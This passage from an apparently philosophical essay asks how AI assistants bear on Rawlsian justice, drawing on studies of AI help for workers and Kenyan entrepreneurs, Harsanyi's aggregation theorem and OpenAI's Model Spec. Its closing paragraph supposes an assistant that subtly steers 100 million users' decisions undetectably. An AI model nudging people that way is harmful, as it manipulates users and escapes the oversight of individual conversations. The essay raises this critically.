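Studies of equal access disagree about who gains more. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a company that gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant. Staff resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. The best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. One explanation is that the assistant had learned from the best workers and passed on what they knew.

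Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in "The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance" (2024). They gave a randomly selected group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor to consult by text message. The mentor made no difference on average, because owners who had been doing well did better with it and those who had been doing badly did worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, on which the advice was less useful.

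The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Customer-service staff answer similar questions all day, and the company has already decided what counts as a good answer. A shop owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Most plans of life are more like running a shop. Both groups used much weaker AI than is now available, so the size of the effects may have changed. But the Kenyan results suggest that giving Chloe and a more successful competitor the same assistant could widen the gap between them, even though they would score the same on an index that counted only access.

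### If means become plentiful

Rawls thought questions of justice arise under moderate scarcity, when there is enough for people to gain by cooperating but too little to satisfy everyone. If AI made most goods very cheap, it might seem that AI systems should focus on people's ends instead of their means.

Suppose everyone's income buys ten times as much as it does now. Ben can afford the violin and has time to practise. Chloe's town can replace its buses and remove its steps, and Ana's convent can pay its bills even if half its members leave. The trustee then has much less reason to prefer more income to less, since few plans need anything that another £10,000 would buy. Ben still lacks three people who want to play with him, and Ana still lacks women who want to join her order. An assistant that understood what they cared about could help them more than one that sent them money.

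But some things would stay scarce. A quartet has four places, however rich the applicants are. If ten people want the only flat next to the concert hall and all become ten times richer, the price rises and the same person gets it. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in "Social Limits to Growth" (1976). A person's share of income still matters for these goods, even when everyone has plenty.

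The other primary goods could matter more than before. If Ben's income comes from AI systems that a few people control, he may be rich only as long as they allow it. His political liberties and a share in the power over those systems would then protect everything else he has. Self-respect could also become harder to maintain if machines did every useful job better than people. On Rawls's account it might survive, since it doesn't depend on being the best at anything. So abundance weakens the case for supplying income much more than the case for supplying primary goods as a whole.

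### One user or everyone

Ben can ignore his assistant, correct it or replace it. If it wrongly concludes that he wants to tour, the mistake affects mainly him, and he can usually correct it before it acts. These are good circumstances for an AI that tries to learn a person's ends, but they don't hold for a system that sets the conditions of life for everyone. Such a system could make the same mistake about billions of people at once, and nobody could go elsewhere.

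The usual proposal for a system of that kind is to combine everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and the system's own preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then it must maximize a weighted sum

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ(x) measures how much person i prefers outcome x. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal because someone behind a veil of ignorance would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem assumes each person can rank every pair of outcomes. Ben can't do this even for two quartets. Comparing the strength of his preferences with Ana's needs a further moral argument, which the theorem doesn't supply.

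Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make practical objections to a single system that plans for everyone. It would need an impossible amount of information and computation. The companies able to build it answer to investors and national governments, so they are unlikely to make it impartial. And whoever controlled it would have immense power. More capable AI may weaken the first objection, but it strengthens the last. These objections apply to a system that distributed primary goods by Rawls's rule as well as to one that pursued everyone's ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have agreed on.

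In explaining its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. It cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and wants models to follow instructions within set limits, even when some people would disagree with the result. This keeps a model from reshaping society according to its own idea of the good, but gives more influence to whoever sets the limits.

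An assistant can also shape everyone's future without trying to. Suppose 100 million people ask the same assistant whether to take a job far from home, and the way it describes the choice makes each of them one percentage point more likely to go. About a million more people will move. None of them could detect the influence, and the assistant may have served each person's ends as well as anyone could, since many would have been equally content to stay. But the towns they leave will have fewer people to join a convent or play in a quartet. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them toward an agenda. The developer would have to check for steering across many conversations, because it would not show up in any single one.
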